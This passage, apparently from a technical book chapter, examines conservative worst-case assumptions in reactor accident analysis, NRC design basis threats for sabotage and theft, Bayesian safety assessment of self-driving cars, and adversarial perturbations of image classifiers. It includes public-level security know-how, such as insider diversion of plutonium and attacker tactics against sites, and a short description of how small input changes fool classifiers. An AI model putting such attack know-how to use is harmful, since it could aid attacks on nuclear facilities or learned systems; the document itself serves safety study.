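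Federal rules say that the low-pressure calculation must include every installed system that reduces pressure. Bordelon and colleagues concluded that all the diesels then had to be running, so they could not assume that one had failed. After a series of test calculations, they chose the failure of a single cooling pump instead. This keeps the assumptions consistent. An analyst who combined the worst pumps from one scenario with the worst sprays from another would be assuming that the same generator had both worked and failed. The NRC accepts departures from its rule on sprays and fans if the applicant shows that the chosen failure and water temperatures are the worst for core cooling as a whole.

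The initial temperature also has two effects. Cold walls condense more steam, which lowers the pressure. But cold air is denser, so a building that starts cold contains more air, which adds to the pressure when the steam heats it. Suppose the air starts at 14.7 psi and the accident heats it to 250°F. The air's share of the pressure rises to about 20.1 psi if it started at 60°F, compared with 18.0 psi if it started at 120°F. The NRC's rule prescribes the cold start, which is cautious only if the effect of the walls outweighs that of the air.

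Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, raise the same difficulty for conservative analysis in general. Analysts often cannot foresee the outcome of a nonlinear process, so they may not know which of two situations is more conservative. Two approximations that are each conservative alone can also stop being conservative when combined.

### Pumps that draw hot water

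Within hours of a large break, the tank that supplies the emergency pumps runs low. The pumps then recirculate the spilled water, which has collected in a sump on the containment floor. In most pressurized water reactors, this water can be well above 212°F (100°C), its boiling point at atmospheric pressure. If the pressure at a pump's inlet falls too low, bubbles form in the water and then collapse inside the pump. This process, called cavitation, reduces the flow and can wear away the metal.

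The NRC's *The Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Reactor Safety Analysis* explains how engineers check for it. They calculate the net positive suction head, the pressure that pushes water into the pump beyond what is needed to stop it boiling, expressed as a height of water:

available head = h_atm + h_static − h_loss − h_vp.

Here h_atm is the head from the pressure of the containment atmosphere, h_static is the head from the height of the water above the pump, h_loss is the head lost to friction and clogged screens, and h_vp is the head equivalent to the vapour pressure, at which water of that temperature boils. The available head must be at least the head the pump requires, which manufacturers measure as the available head at which cavitation has reduced the pump's output by 3 per cent.

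The cautious assumptions here are again low containment pressure, but now with hot sump water. Neither of the other two analyses combines them. The cold sprays in the fuel analysis lower the pressure but would also cool the sump, and the poor heat removal in the building analysis leaves both the water hot and the pressure high.

For many pressurized water reactors, analysts assume that the containment pressure equals the vapour pressure of the sump water. The first and last terms then cancel, and only h_static − h_loss remains. The NRC staff consider this assumption conservative because it ignores the air in the building, which would add to the pressure.

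But it relies on the building staying sealed. Suppose the water stands 20 feet above the pump and loses 5 feet of head on the way, leaving 15 feet. At 230°F the vapour pressure exceeds atmospheric pressure by about 6 psi, equivalent to nearly 15 feet of hot water. If the containment leaked down to atmospheric pressure, the pump would have almost no suction head until the water boiled and cooled.

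Around 2010, when the NRC staff wrote their paper, 60 pressurized water reactors and 19 boiling water reactors relied on accident pressure in this way. The agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had criticised the practice. Nuclear plants are supposed to have independent barriers, but here a leak in the building could also stop the pumps that cool the fuel. The staff pointed out that other parts of the safety analysis, including the calculations of core cooling and radiation doses, already assume an intact containment. They also acknowledged that their guidance was inconsistent. An early guide did not allow credit for accident pressure, and a later one allowed it at existing plants whose design could not practicably be changed. Their proposed guidance included quantifying the margins and uncertainty, and considering the danger of overcooling the containment.

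The committee objects to the scope of the analysis. Each of the three checks may use a suitable load for an intact building, but a leak in the building would affect the fuel, the pumps and the public in the same accident. A more pessimistic containment pressure would not cover that accident if it stayed within the range for an intact building.

### What stacked caution costs

Appendix K of the US reactor regulations, which took effect in 1974, prescribes most of the model for the fuel check. Bordelon and colleagues explain that the analyst must assume that the reactor was running at 102 per cent of its licensed power and that radioactive decay produces 20 per cent more heat than the industry standard predicted. The analyst also uses the point in the fuel's life that gives the hottest cladding, and assumes that the main coolant pumps have seized if that makes the cladding hotter.

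Appendix K requires the analyst to multiply the calculated outflow by at least three factors between 0.6 and 1.0, rather than assume that the fastest leak is the worst. If the cladding is hottest at the low end, the analyst has to continue below 0.6 until the temperature stops rising. The analyst is therefore searching for the worst case within a set of loads, although most of the other assumptions stay fixed at pessimistic values.

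Kessler and Fader (1977) reported how relaxing some of these assumptions changed the results for the System 80 reactor, made by Combustion Engineering. The company's engineers set the peak power in the core so that the Appendix K model gave a cladding temperature of about 2,200°F, the legal limit. They then repeated the calculation at the same power, using their best estimates of the real conditions. The peak temperature was 980°F (544°C) lower, or roughly 1,220°F. Kessler and Fader stated that the cladding would neither oxidise nor rupture at such temperatures.

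Between the two calculations, the engineers changed the type of break, the decay heat, the flow through the break, the behaviour of the pumps and the equipment available. They also replaced the pessimistic values for the containment, including those for condensation on the walls, with nominal ones. The 980°F is therefore the combined effect of many changes and can't be attributed to the low containment pressure alone. Kessler and Fader also gave no confidence level for their realistic figure. Still, the difference is large, and it matters in practice because the pessimistic model determines how much power the operator may draw from the hottest part of the core.

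### Best-estimate analysis and its uncertainty

The alternative is to model the accident as realistically as possible and account for the uncertainty explicitly. An analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, then runs the computer model many times, each time with new values drawn at random from those distributions. The spread of the results shows how far the outcome could vary.

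In principle, this largely removes the conflict over containment pressure. Each run represents one possible accident, with a single containment pressure that follows from the sprays, walls and leak in that run. A run with efficient sprays may be bad for the fuel but good for the building, and the analyst doesn't need to decide beforehand which direction is cautious. The analyst still needs to choose the distributions well, because one that is too narrow will make every output look more certain than it is.

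A common criterion is "95/95", meaning 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of possible outcomes are below the limit. If the analyst does N runs, the chance that the largest result is higher than 95 per cent of all possible results is

1 − 0.95^N.

This first exceeds 0.95 at N = 59. If 59 runs all stay below the limit, the plant meets the criterion, whatever the shape of the distribution.

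Since the regulations changed in 1988, plant owners in the United States have been able to choose between best-estimate analysis with uncertainty and the Appendix K model. The NRC cites both Appendix K and its guide to best-estimate calculations in the 2007 review plan, and it runs its own best-estimate calculations to check its risk models. But in its guidance for the containment building, the NRC still tells analysts to choose the release of water and energy that will maximise the pressure after the accident. In Britain, EDF Energy used best-estimate assumptions for the short-term load that a complete pipe rupture puts on the containment of the UK EPR reactor. Realistic methods are thus officially accepted, but they have not fully replaced the pair of opposed analyses.

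Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, are not satisfied with the 95/95 criterion. They drew four samples of 100 results from the same distribution and compared each sample's largest value with a limit of 40. Three samples passed, with maxima of 33, 38 and 36, but the fourth reached 53 and failed. They then drew one sample of 58 results and a thousand more of the same size. The largest value was higher than the first sample's in 224 of the thousand. They concluded that the method needs a larger safety margin.

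That seems to require more than the criterion does, since the criterion allows up to 5 per cent of outcomes to exceed the limit. In Pál and Makai's own simulation, the largest value was above the true 95 per cent point in 949 of the thousand samples, almost exactly as the formula predicts. Their results do show why an applicant must not repeat a failed analysis with new random numbers. A plant that exceeds the limit in 5 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 59 runs, but about a 39 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

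### Passing each limit separately

Peak cladding temperature is one of several limits on the fuel. Oxidation may not consume more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and no more than 1 per cent of all the cladding may react with water or steam to produce hydrogen. A plant is safe only if it stays within every limit during the same accident.

To show why separate tests do not establish this, Pál and Makai simulated 100 runs with two outputs, each of which had to stay between −2 and 2. Each output passed in 98 runs, so an analyst can infer with 95 per cent confidence that each, taken alone, has at least a 0.9383 chance of passing. But the two outputs failed in different runs, so only 96 runs met both limits, and the lower bound for meeting both is 0.9108.

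| Test | Successful runs | Lower bound at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First output alone | 98 | 0.9383 |
| Second output alone | 98 | 0.9383 |
| Both outputs in the same run | 96 | 0.9108 |

Pál and Makai chose the distribution themselves, so we can check the answer. Each output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and stays within its limits about 95.4 per cent of the time. The two outputs were almost independent, so both stay within their limits about 91.1 per cent of the time. This means 0.9383 is a correct lower bound for each output taken alone, but not for the whole system.

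In a second simulation the outputs were strongly correlated. The separate bounds were 0.9534 and 0.9383, and the joint bound was also 0.9383, so the failures of one output coincided with failures of the other. Across the two examples, the joint bound fell below both separate bounds only when the correlation was weak, although Pál and Makai warn against testing correlated outputs separately. Positive correlation makes failures overlap, and the joint bound falls furthest below the separate bounds when each failed run fails in only one way.

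The remedy takes little extra work if all the outputs come from the same runs. The analyst counts a run as a success only if it meets every limit, then calculates one bound from the number of successes. If only the separate results are available, the analyst can add the upper bounds on the failure probabilities. In the first example, each output has a failure probability of up to 0.0617, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.1234, and the joint success rate is at least 0.8766. The confidence also drops from 95 to 90 per cent, because either bound could be wrong.

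Separate checks can be combined when each uses a true bounding load. If no accident in scope can overheat the fuel and none can burst the building, then every accident in scope meets both limits, even though the two analyses assumed incompatible pressures. The opposed containment analyses are meant to provide this kind of guarantee. Analysts must show that the chosen inputs are the worst for each check, including inputs with opposing effects on the result, such as the initial temperature or a failed diesel generator.

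## Nuclear site security: separate attackers for sabotage and theft

Nuclear sites in the United States must also defend against attackers who want to release radiation or steal material for a bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a design basis threat to describe the attackers a site must be able to defeat. *U.S. Design Basis Threat Requirements* (Varnado, 2011) defines this as a profile of an adversary's type, composition and capabilities. The NRC's rules have included such threats since 1979, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. Each operator designs a defence to suit its site, and the NRC reviews the plans.

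The rules contain one threat for radiological sabotage and another for theft. Sabotage means any deliberate act against a plant or shipment that could endanger the public through radiation. The theft threat covers stealing or diverting a "formula quantity" of weapons-usable material, which is 5,000 grams or more by this count:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium).

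Uranium-235 counts only in uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent. Five kilograms of it are enough, or two kilograms of plutonium.

### Two descriptions of nearly the same attacker

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (10 CFR 73.1) describes the sabotage and theft threats almost word for word the same in the version of July 2026. Each includes a violent assault, or an attack by stealth or deception. The attackers may come as one group through one entry point, several groups through several entry points, a mix of groups and individuals, or individuals through separate entry points. They have military training, are willing to die, and know which equipment or locations to target. They have inside help, automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, and land and water vehicles. Each threat also includes an internal threat, land and water vehicle bombs,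 and a cyber attack.

The only substantive difference is that saboteurs may use vehicles to bring people and equipment "to the proximity of vital areas", while the thieves' vehicles have no stated destination.

The sabotage and theft threats used to differ more. The present text comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which compares it with the old wording.

| Element | Sabotage, before 2007 | Theft, before 2007 | Both, since 2007 |
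|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking force | Several persons | A small group, able to split into two or more teams | Any of the four groupings above |
| Transport | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land vehicles | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bomb | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | None | Land or water, perhaps timed with an assault |
| Insiders acting alone | An employee in any position | An employee in any position, or a conspiracy | "An internal threat" |
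| Cyber attack | None | None | Included |

The new text lets the saboteurs split into teams, as the thieves already could, and gives the thieves the vehicle bombs that the saboteurs already had. Both groups also gain boats and computers. The old theft threat mentioned conspirators with small tools, substitute material or false documents, but the new text mentions only "an internal threat" because the NRC wanted flexibility in defining the insider. The broader phrase still covers such a conspiracy, but readers no longer have a reminder to test for it.

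The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the legal requirements for the two threats are now "the same" and the differences are in its guidance. The agency does not publish its separate documents on sabotage and theft, which give details such as weapons and ammunition. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the assumed thieves outnumber the assumed saboteurs or carry different explosives.

Some commenters called this secret rulemaking, because the NRC could change the details without public notice. The agency replied that the guidance isn't legally binding and that the published rule contains all the legal requirements a site must meet. It can revise the guidance without amending the rule, as long as the changes stay within the rule's wording.

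### Which sites face which attacker

Keeping the sabotage and theft threats separate lets the NRC apply one without the other. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General performance objective and requirements*, a fuel plant with a formula quantity of strategic special nuclear material must defend against both, while other sites have lighter duties.

| Site | Sabotage threat | Theft threat |
|---|---|---|
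| Fuel plant with a formula quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Power reactor | Yes | No |
| Spent-fuel store under a reactor's general licence | Yes, without the waterborne bomb | No |
| Spent-fuel store with its own licence | No | No |
| Research reactor with a formula quantity | No | No, but other rules against theft apply |

Power reactors don't have to plan for the theft threat because their spent fuel is too large, hot and radioactive to attract thieves. An exception arose in 2005, when the NRC allowed the Catawba plant to test four assemblies of mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. The assemblies technically met the definition of a formula quantity, so the theft threat applied to a plant whose security was designed against sabotage. But each assembly was over 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and contained less than 6 per cent plutonium by weight. Making a bomb would have required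 a large amount of this fuel and an elaborate process to extract the plutonium, so the NRC exempted Catawba from several of the theft requirements.

Research reactors were more contentious. Two commenters argued in the 2007 rulemaking that a reactor with enough highly enriched uranium should protect it to the same standard as any other site with the same quantity. The NRC disagreed, saying that most of these reactors hold limited quantities in forms that are hard to handle or disperse. These reactors instead follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional requirements for physical protection at non-power reactors*.

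Another commenter asked why two spent-fuel stores with nearly identical fuel in identical casks should have to defend against different threats because of their licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted that the rules were inconsistent but said both kinds of store had equivalent protection in practice, partly because of a 2002 order. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed letting general-licence stores outside an operating reactor's protected area drop the design basis threat too.

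The exemptions in 10 CFR 73.1 also differ between the two kinds of attacker. Certain licensees outside the fuel-cycle industry need not plan for vehicle bombs under either threat. They are also exempt from the clause on saboteurs' vehicles, but not from the one on thieves' vehicles. The NRC does not explain this difference, though thieves obviously need a vehicle to get away.

### A thief has to leave

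The official rules do lead to different protection strategies. At power reactors, security aims to prevent serious damage to the core and sabotage of spent fuel. Operators identify "target sets", the combinations of equipment that attackers would have to disable, and practise defending them.

Fuel plants with formula quantities must also keep intruders out, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites* adds two duties that address theft. The plant must track the identity, quantity and movement of the material inside the areas where it is kept. It must also have barriers that channel people towards exit control points, where staff confirm what material is leaving, how much, and who is taking it. The plant's guards must show in exercises that they can respond to attempts to steal material.

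Suppose saboteurs and thieves both need three minutes after the alarm to reach their target. The saboteurs need one more minute to plant a charge, so they finish after four. The thieves need two more minutes to load the material and three to get out, so they finish after eight. Guards who arrive after six minutes catch the thieves but are too late to stop the saboteurs. If speed were all that mattered, sabotage would be the bounding load and a separate theft threat would add nothing.

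But an employee could also carry out 10 grams of plutonium a week, which adds up to two kilograms in just under four years. This thief never breaks in or sets off an alarm, so the speed of the guards is irrelevant. Only good records and exit checks would expose the loss, and defeating every armed saboteur would not test either of them.

### How strong should the attacker be?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued orders in 2003 that tightened its design basis threats. In 2005 Congress told it to revise the rule and consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large explosives and several coordinated teams. The agency received 919 comments, many of which asked it to assume a stronger attacker.

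Some commenters wanted the NRC to assume at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001, and others wanted up to two dozen. The NRC will not publish its number, but it described how it chose it. Its staff analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks, including a few unusually large ones, and separately studied attacks on protected facilities and terrorist training manuals. The NRC noted that one US government report counted 11 September as four separate hijackings, while the FBI counted it as a single act by four teams. The same event can therefore be counted as one attack by 19 people or as four attacks by about five people each.

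About 820 comments concerned attacks from the air. Many supported "beamhenges", screens of steel beams and cables that would stop an airliner before it hit the plant. The NRC left aircraft out of the threat. It argued that shooting one down takes military weapons, so active defence belongs to the armed forces and aviation security. Instead, plants had to prepare measures to limit the damage. Studies of a limited number of plants had found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

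The dispute over aircraft was about the NRC's general standard, which limits the threat to attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". Commenters found this vague and suspected that it was really based on cost. The agency answered that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, and that it had not done so. The limit reflects the weapons and tactics that private guards may legally use. Cost could, however, influence the agency's guidance on how to comply.

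This standard depends on the strength of the defender, as if engineers chose a design flood based on how high a wall a town could build. The resulting threat does not cover every possible attacker, and the NRC said that it does not represent the "worst case". That is reasonable if someone else deals with the stronger attackers, so several commenters wanted a clear line between the duties of operators and those of the government. The NRC thought such a line was neither possible nor desirable, and preferred to have guards, police and federal agencies plan their responses together. This avoids arguments about responsibility during an attack, but it makes it harder to check in advance that someone is responsible for each serious threat.

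### When somebody chooses the load

Engineers can use weather records to estimate the strength of a once-in-700-years wind. The NRC had only a few attacks on protected facilities to study, and even a long quiet period would be hard to interpret, since good defences may have deterred attackers. Staff therefore look at tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and regularly review the threat with intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

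Attackers can also study the defence before they act, whereas the wind on a roof does not depend on the roof's strength. Suppose intruders have a 10 per cent chance of getting through a site's north gate and a 40 per cent chance at the south gate. If they picked a gate at random, they would succeed 25 per cent of the time, and strengthening the north gate until their chance there was 2 per cent would reduce this to 21 per cent. Intruders who know the site would choose the south gate and succeed 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the north gate had been strengthened.

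In the notation used for bounding loads, let A be the set of attacks that the attacker budget allows and d the site's defences. The severity of attack a for failure mode k is now g_k(a, d), and an attacker who wants to cause k looks for

max g_k(a, d), over every attack a in A.

Changing d can change which attack is worst, so an attack that bounded the others last year may no longer do so after the site moves a fence. Changing k can also change which attack is worst, even if A and d stay fixed, so saboteurs and thieves with the same equipment may attack differently.

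An envelope does not solve this problem, because some tactics exclude each other. A force of fixed size cannot attack as one group and also split up across four entrances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that splitting up does not always help the attackers. In its mock attacks, the attackers can study the site's defences before deciding whether to split up.

The draft rule described attackers "capable of operating as one or more teams", and commenters objected that an operator could read "or" as permission to plan for one team and ignore the rest. A licensing board had already pointed out the ambiguity in the Catawba case. The NRC did not fully agree, but it rewrote the clause to require a defence against "each" way of grouping the attackers. A plan now fails if it works only against one large group or only against several small ones.

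Another commenter wanted a separate threat defined for each plant, because plants differ in location and surrounding population. The NRC kept the attackers' characteristics the same across comparable sites and used each site's security plan and mock attacks to account for the differences. It can assume the same attackers at these sites because the search for the worst attack is done separately at each one.

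The quality of that search depends on the people who carry it out. In 2007, the security company Wackenhut managed the mock attackers and also supplied many of the guards they were testing. The NRC acknowledged that this could look like a conflict of interest, but said that it designed and judged the exercises itself, that some of the attackers came from other employers, and that nobody attacked their home site. These precautions reduce the temptation to go easy on the guards but cannot guarantee a thorough search.

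All these difficulties would arise even if a site's fences and locks were perfectly predictable. Learned systems add a separate problem because they can respond irregularly to small changes in their input.

Under the June 2026 proposal, more would depend on the sabotage threat. A reactor operator could choose to look for "achievable target sets", which the attackers in the design basis threat could disable and whose loss would irreversibly lead to a radiation dose above set limits. If the reactor had none, even assuming no guards, alarms or operator action, it would be exempt from most of the physical protection rule. It would still have to follow other security rules, including those on nuclear material, so showing that sabotage could not succeed would not be enough to address theft.

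For other reactors, the proposal would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and cut tactical drills from four a year to two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, and maintains that security would remain adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists contends in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could "dramatically weaken" their protection. An operator who relied on the new exemption would have few guards to fall back on if the design basis threat proved too mild.

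## Self-driving cars: a cautious prior for one claim is optimistic for another

Companies test self-driving cars on public roads partly to show how rarely they fail. But a test with no failures is compatible with many failure rates, so the conclusion an assessor can draw also depends on what they believed before the test. Like a threat load, that belief can be cautious for one claim and optimistic for another.

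Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, treat every mile as an independent trial with the same unknown probability X of a fatal accident. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior distribution for how likely each value of X seemed before the test, then gives more weight to values that make the test results likely. If there are few or no accidents, the assessor's conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Assessors often choose a complete prior because it is mathematically convenient, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this adds unjustified assumptions.

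### Stating only part of a belief

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Infinitely many priors agree with those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the worst result for the claim being assessed. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the method for conventional software, and Zhao and colleagues extended it to tests with occasional failures.

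Their assessor has two beliefs:

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1.

The developer's target for the failure rate is ε, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets it. This confidence could come from simulations, or from checking a simple backup system that stops the car. The floor p_l is the lowest credible failure rate, which is above zero because a tyre could burst even if the software were perfect.

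Suppose the car has k failures in n miles, and the claim is that X is at most p, for some p above ε. According to their Theorem 1, the worst prior puts all its probability on two rates. It gives probability θ to a rate x_1 between p_l and ε, and the remaining 1 − θ to a rate x_2 just above p or higher. The lowest confidence in the claim that the assessor's beliefs allow is then

θ · L(x_1) / [θ · L(x_1) + (1 − θ) · L(x_2)], where L(x) = x^k · (1 − x)^(n−k).

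L(x) is the probability of the observed record if the failure rate is x. In the worst case, x_1 is the rate meeting the target that makes the record least likely, and x_2 is the rate violating the claim that makes it most likely. If p is below ε, the lowest confidence is zero no matter how far the car drives, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is better than the target.

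For a record without failures, x_1 is ε and x_2 is just above p. Zhao and colleagues took the human fatality rate as 1.09 per 100 million miles and set the target at a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a fatality to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. In their 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock got 275 million from a classical calculation, which doesn't use prior beliefs. A conservative method can therefore require less testing than a conventional one if the assessor has good evidence beforehand.

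A single fatality can move the worst x_1 from the top of its range to the bottom. The safer a car is, the harder it is to explain the accident as bad luck, so the cautious assumption is now that a car which meets the target would have the lowest credible rate. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. To claim a rate of at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, the assessor who was 90 per cent sure needs about 186 million miles if no fatality occurs and 3.88 billion if one does. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the assessor would need about 2.2 billion miles after one fatality, so allowing for safer cars makes the assessment stricter in this case, even though it sounds optimistic.

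### Borrowing the worst prior from another claim

Assessors may also want the expected failure rate, which is the average over the rates they still consider possible, or the chance of no failure in a given period. Zhao and colleagues point out that no single prior gives the most pessimistic answer to every such question. They think people are likely to take an assumption that is conservative for one measure and trust it for the others.

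For example, suppose an assessor gives a 50 per cent chance that a system's failure rate is at most 0.00001, and the system then completes 1,000 trials without failure. If the claim is that the rate is below 0.01, the worst prior puts half the probability at 0.00001 and the other half just above 0.01. A system with a failure rate of 0.01 would complete 1,000 trials without failure only about once in 23,000 attempts. The record therefore almost rules out the higher rate, and the expected failure rate is about 0.00001.

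If the second half of the prior is at 0.001 instead, a system with that failure rate would pass the test 37 per cent of the time, so after a pass there is still a 27 per cent chance that 0.001 is the true rate. The expected failure rate is then about 0.00028, or about 27 times higher. It peaks at about 0.00029, or 28 times higher, when the second half is near 0.0013.

| Rate given the other 50 per cent | Confidence that the rate is at most 0.01 | Confidence that it is at most 0.0001 | Expected rate |
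|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always fails) | 100% | 100% | 0.000010 |
| Just above 0.01 | 99.996% | 99.996% | 0.000010 |
| 0.0013 | 100% | 78% | 0.000288 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 73% | 0.000278 |
| Just above 0.0001 | 100% | 52% | 0.000053 |

Each of the three questions has a different worst prior. Choosing the wrong one hardly matters for the first question, where confidence is at least 99.996 per cent with any of them, but it matters a great deal for the other two. The prior in the top row gives the most favourable answer to every question, although it looks the most pessimistic. It allows for a system that always fails, but one successful trial rules that out. The dangerous value lies between the extremes, just as a half-full tank sloshes more than a full one.

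In one chart, Zhao and colleagues used the worst prior for the expected rate to calculate confidence in a bound. In another, they used the worst prior for the bound to calculate the expected rate. Both results were too optimistic, except at the one number of miles where the two priors coincide. In the example above, with a bound of 0.01, the priors coincide at about 127 trials.

Any error from using the borrowed prior will be optimistic. The worst case for a claim is the worst result given by any prior that fits the assessor's beliefs. The borrowed prior is one of these, so its result can't be worse than the worst case and will usually be better.

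### From beliefs to threat loads

The same reasoning applies to threat loads. Let s_j be the worst load in scope for failure mode j. For any other mode k,

g_k(s_j) ≤ max g_k(s), over every load s in scope.

An engineer who reuses s_j for mode k may therefore understate the severity of the worst load, as with the opposed containment pressures in a reactor accident, but cannot overstate it. An invented load from outside the scope can be too severe or too mild. The same remedy applies here, so the assessor can state one set of beliefs for all the claims, as long as they search for the worst prior separately for each one.

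But the theorem is about beliefs, and the unknown failure rate in it isn't affected by anything the assessor or developer does. An attacker who finds an input that makes a car crash can use it repeatedly. A million uneventful miles of ordinary traffic are weak evidence of how long an attacker would take to find such an input, so the mileage figures above do not apply to attacks.

Even ordinary driving may not fit the model, because successive trials can depend on each other. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates worst-case confidence when the assessor has some doubt that trials are independent. In its example, this confidence first rises as the failure-free run gets longer, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run may show only that conditions stayed easy enough for even an unreliable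 system to survive.

### Moving to another city

A company may want to use its record in one city to support a claim about another. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a fatality, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver there. If the assessor is certain that the car is at least as safe in city B as in city A, the car needs no further testing. At 99 per cent certainty, it needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles in B, and at 80 per cent, about 170 million.

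The last figure is odd, because 69 million miles were enough in city A without any earlier record. This is because the assessor began with 90 per cent confidence that the car met its target in A, but for B has only the comparison with A.

More good results in A strengthen the claim about A, but they can eventually weaken the claim about B. At first they suggest that the car is safe in both cities. After a very long clean record in A, however, the worst prior puts more and more weight on the possibility that A is exceptionally safe and B is worse.

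*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which the car meets adverse scenarios 14 per cent of the time in the old setting and 9 per cent in the new one. This difference motivates 90 per cent confidence in the comparison between the two settings. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raises the worst-case confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899. It levels off there because more evidence from the old setting cannot make up for the doubt about the comparison.

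### One test budget for several claims

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out the worst prior for a different kind of claim, that software will handle its next m demands without failure. They call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute" because the worst prior depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim.

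They compared it with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For the conservative calculation, they kept only that prior's probabilities that the rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher. They then calculated how many demands the software must first handle without failure.

| Claim | Uniform prior | Worst prior for the claim |
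|---|---|---|
| 99.0% chance of handling the next 46 demands | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 90.2% chance of handling the next 500 | 4,602 | 49,322 |
| 82.2% chance of handling the next 1,000 | 4,602 | 51,882 |

With the uniform prior, the same 4,602 demands support all three claims. The conservative assessor needs about ten times as many, and a slightly different number for each claim. The largest number would cover all three, so the claims can still share a test budget once somebody has calculated each number. Salako and Muhammad leave to future work a method that handles several kinds of claim at once. *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints* (2026) contains a more general theorem, in which the worst prior again places each stated probability at a single point in its region.

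### False alarms and missed hazards

The claims so far concern one kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that watches a car's driving software and either allows its next action or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly (a false alarm) or miss a hazard. Suppose the claim concerns the total rate of both errors, and the test log records each failure but not its type.

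The type of error matters for a claim about the total only if there has been a failure. Salako and Muhammad then supposed that the monitor makes one error after about 900 billion correct classifications. If the assessor knows the type of error, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct classifications to restore 95 per cent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as when the log omits the type. So the analysis that leaves out the type, which was meant to be conservative, is far too optimistic.

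This happens because each type of error has its own worst prior. After a false alarm, the cautious assumption is that a good monitor would almost never raise one and that nearly all its errors would be missed hazards. The false alarm is then strong evidence that this monitor is not good. After a missed hazard, the cautious assumption is that nearly all of a good monitor's errors would be false alarms. An assessor who doesn't know which type of error occurred has to use one prior for both, and no prior can make both types almost impossible for a good monitor while keeping its total error rate close to the target.

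The figure of 10 trillion also relies on a belief that even a good monitor makes each type of error at some minimum rate. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the total rate, a good monitor might never make one of the two errors. A single observed error then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of further success restores it.

When the log omits the failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible split and using the lowest value. For two failures, the assessor would check two false alarms, two missed hazards, and one of each. Using the lowest value is safe because, for any given prior, the confidence from the pooled record is a weighted average of the confidences from the separate splits, so it cannot be below the lowest of them.

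## Image classifiers: defending against one kind of perturbation and meeting another

The mileage figures for self-driving cars hold only if nobody is looking for inputs that make a car fail. Researchers who study image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "stop sign", assume that an attacker is looking for such inputs. An attacker can often change a photograph too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier give the wrong label. Classifiers learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a written specification, so their designers cannot look up which pictures will fool them.

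Most of this research is about one failure mode, a wrong label, and several kinds of change that can cause it. A safety case that covers several harms has the same problem if those harms involve different attackers. For example, someone who uploads a picture to a website can alter every pixel slightly, while someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can alter only a small patch, but as strongly as they like.

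### Three ways to measure a change

A digital image is a list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a common test set, measure 32 by 32 pixels and have three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a change δ to the image x. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) states the usual threat load as a set:

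all images x + δ for which the size of δ is at most ε.

The limit ε works like an attacker budget. Evaluators often assume that the attacker can also see the model's inner workings, which *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes as the most challenging scenario. "Size" has three common definitions:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
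- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.

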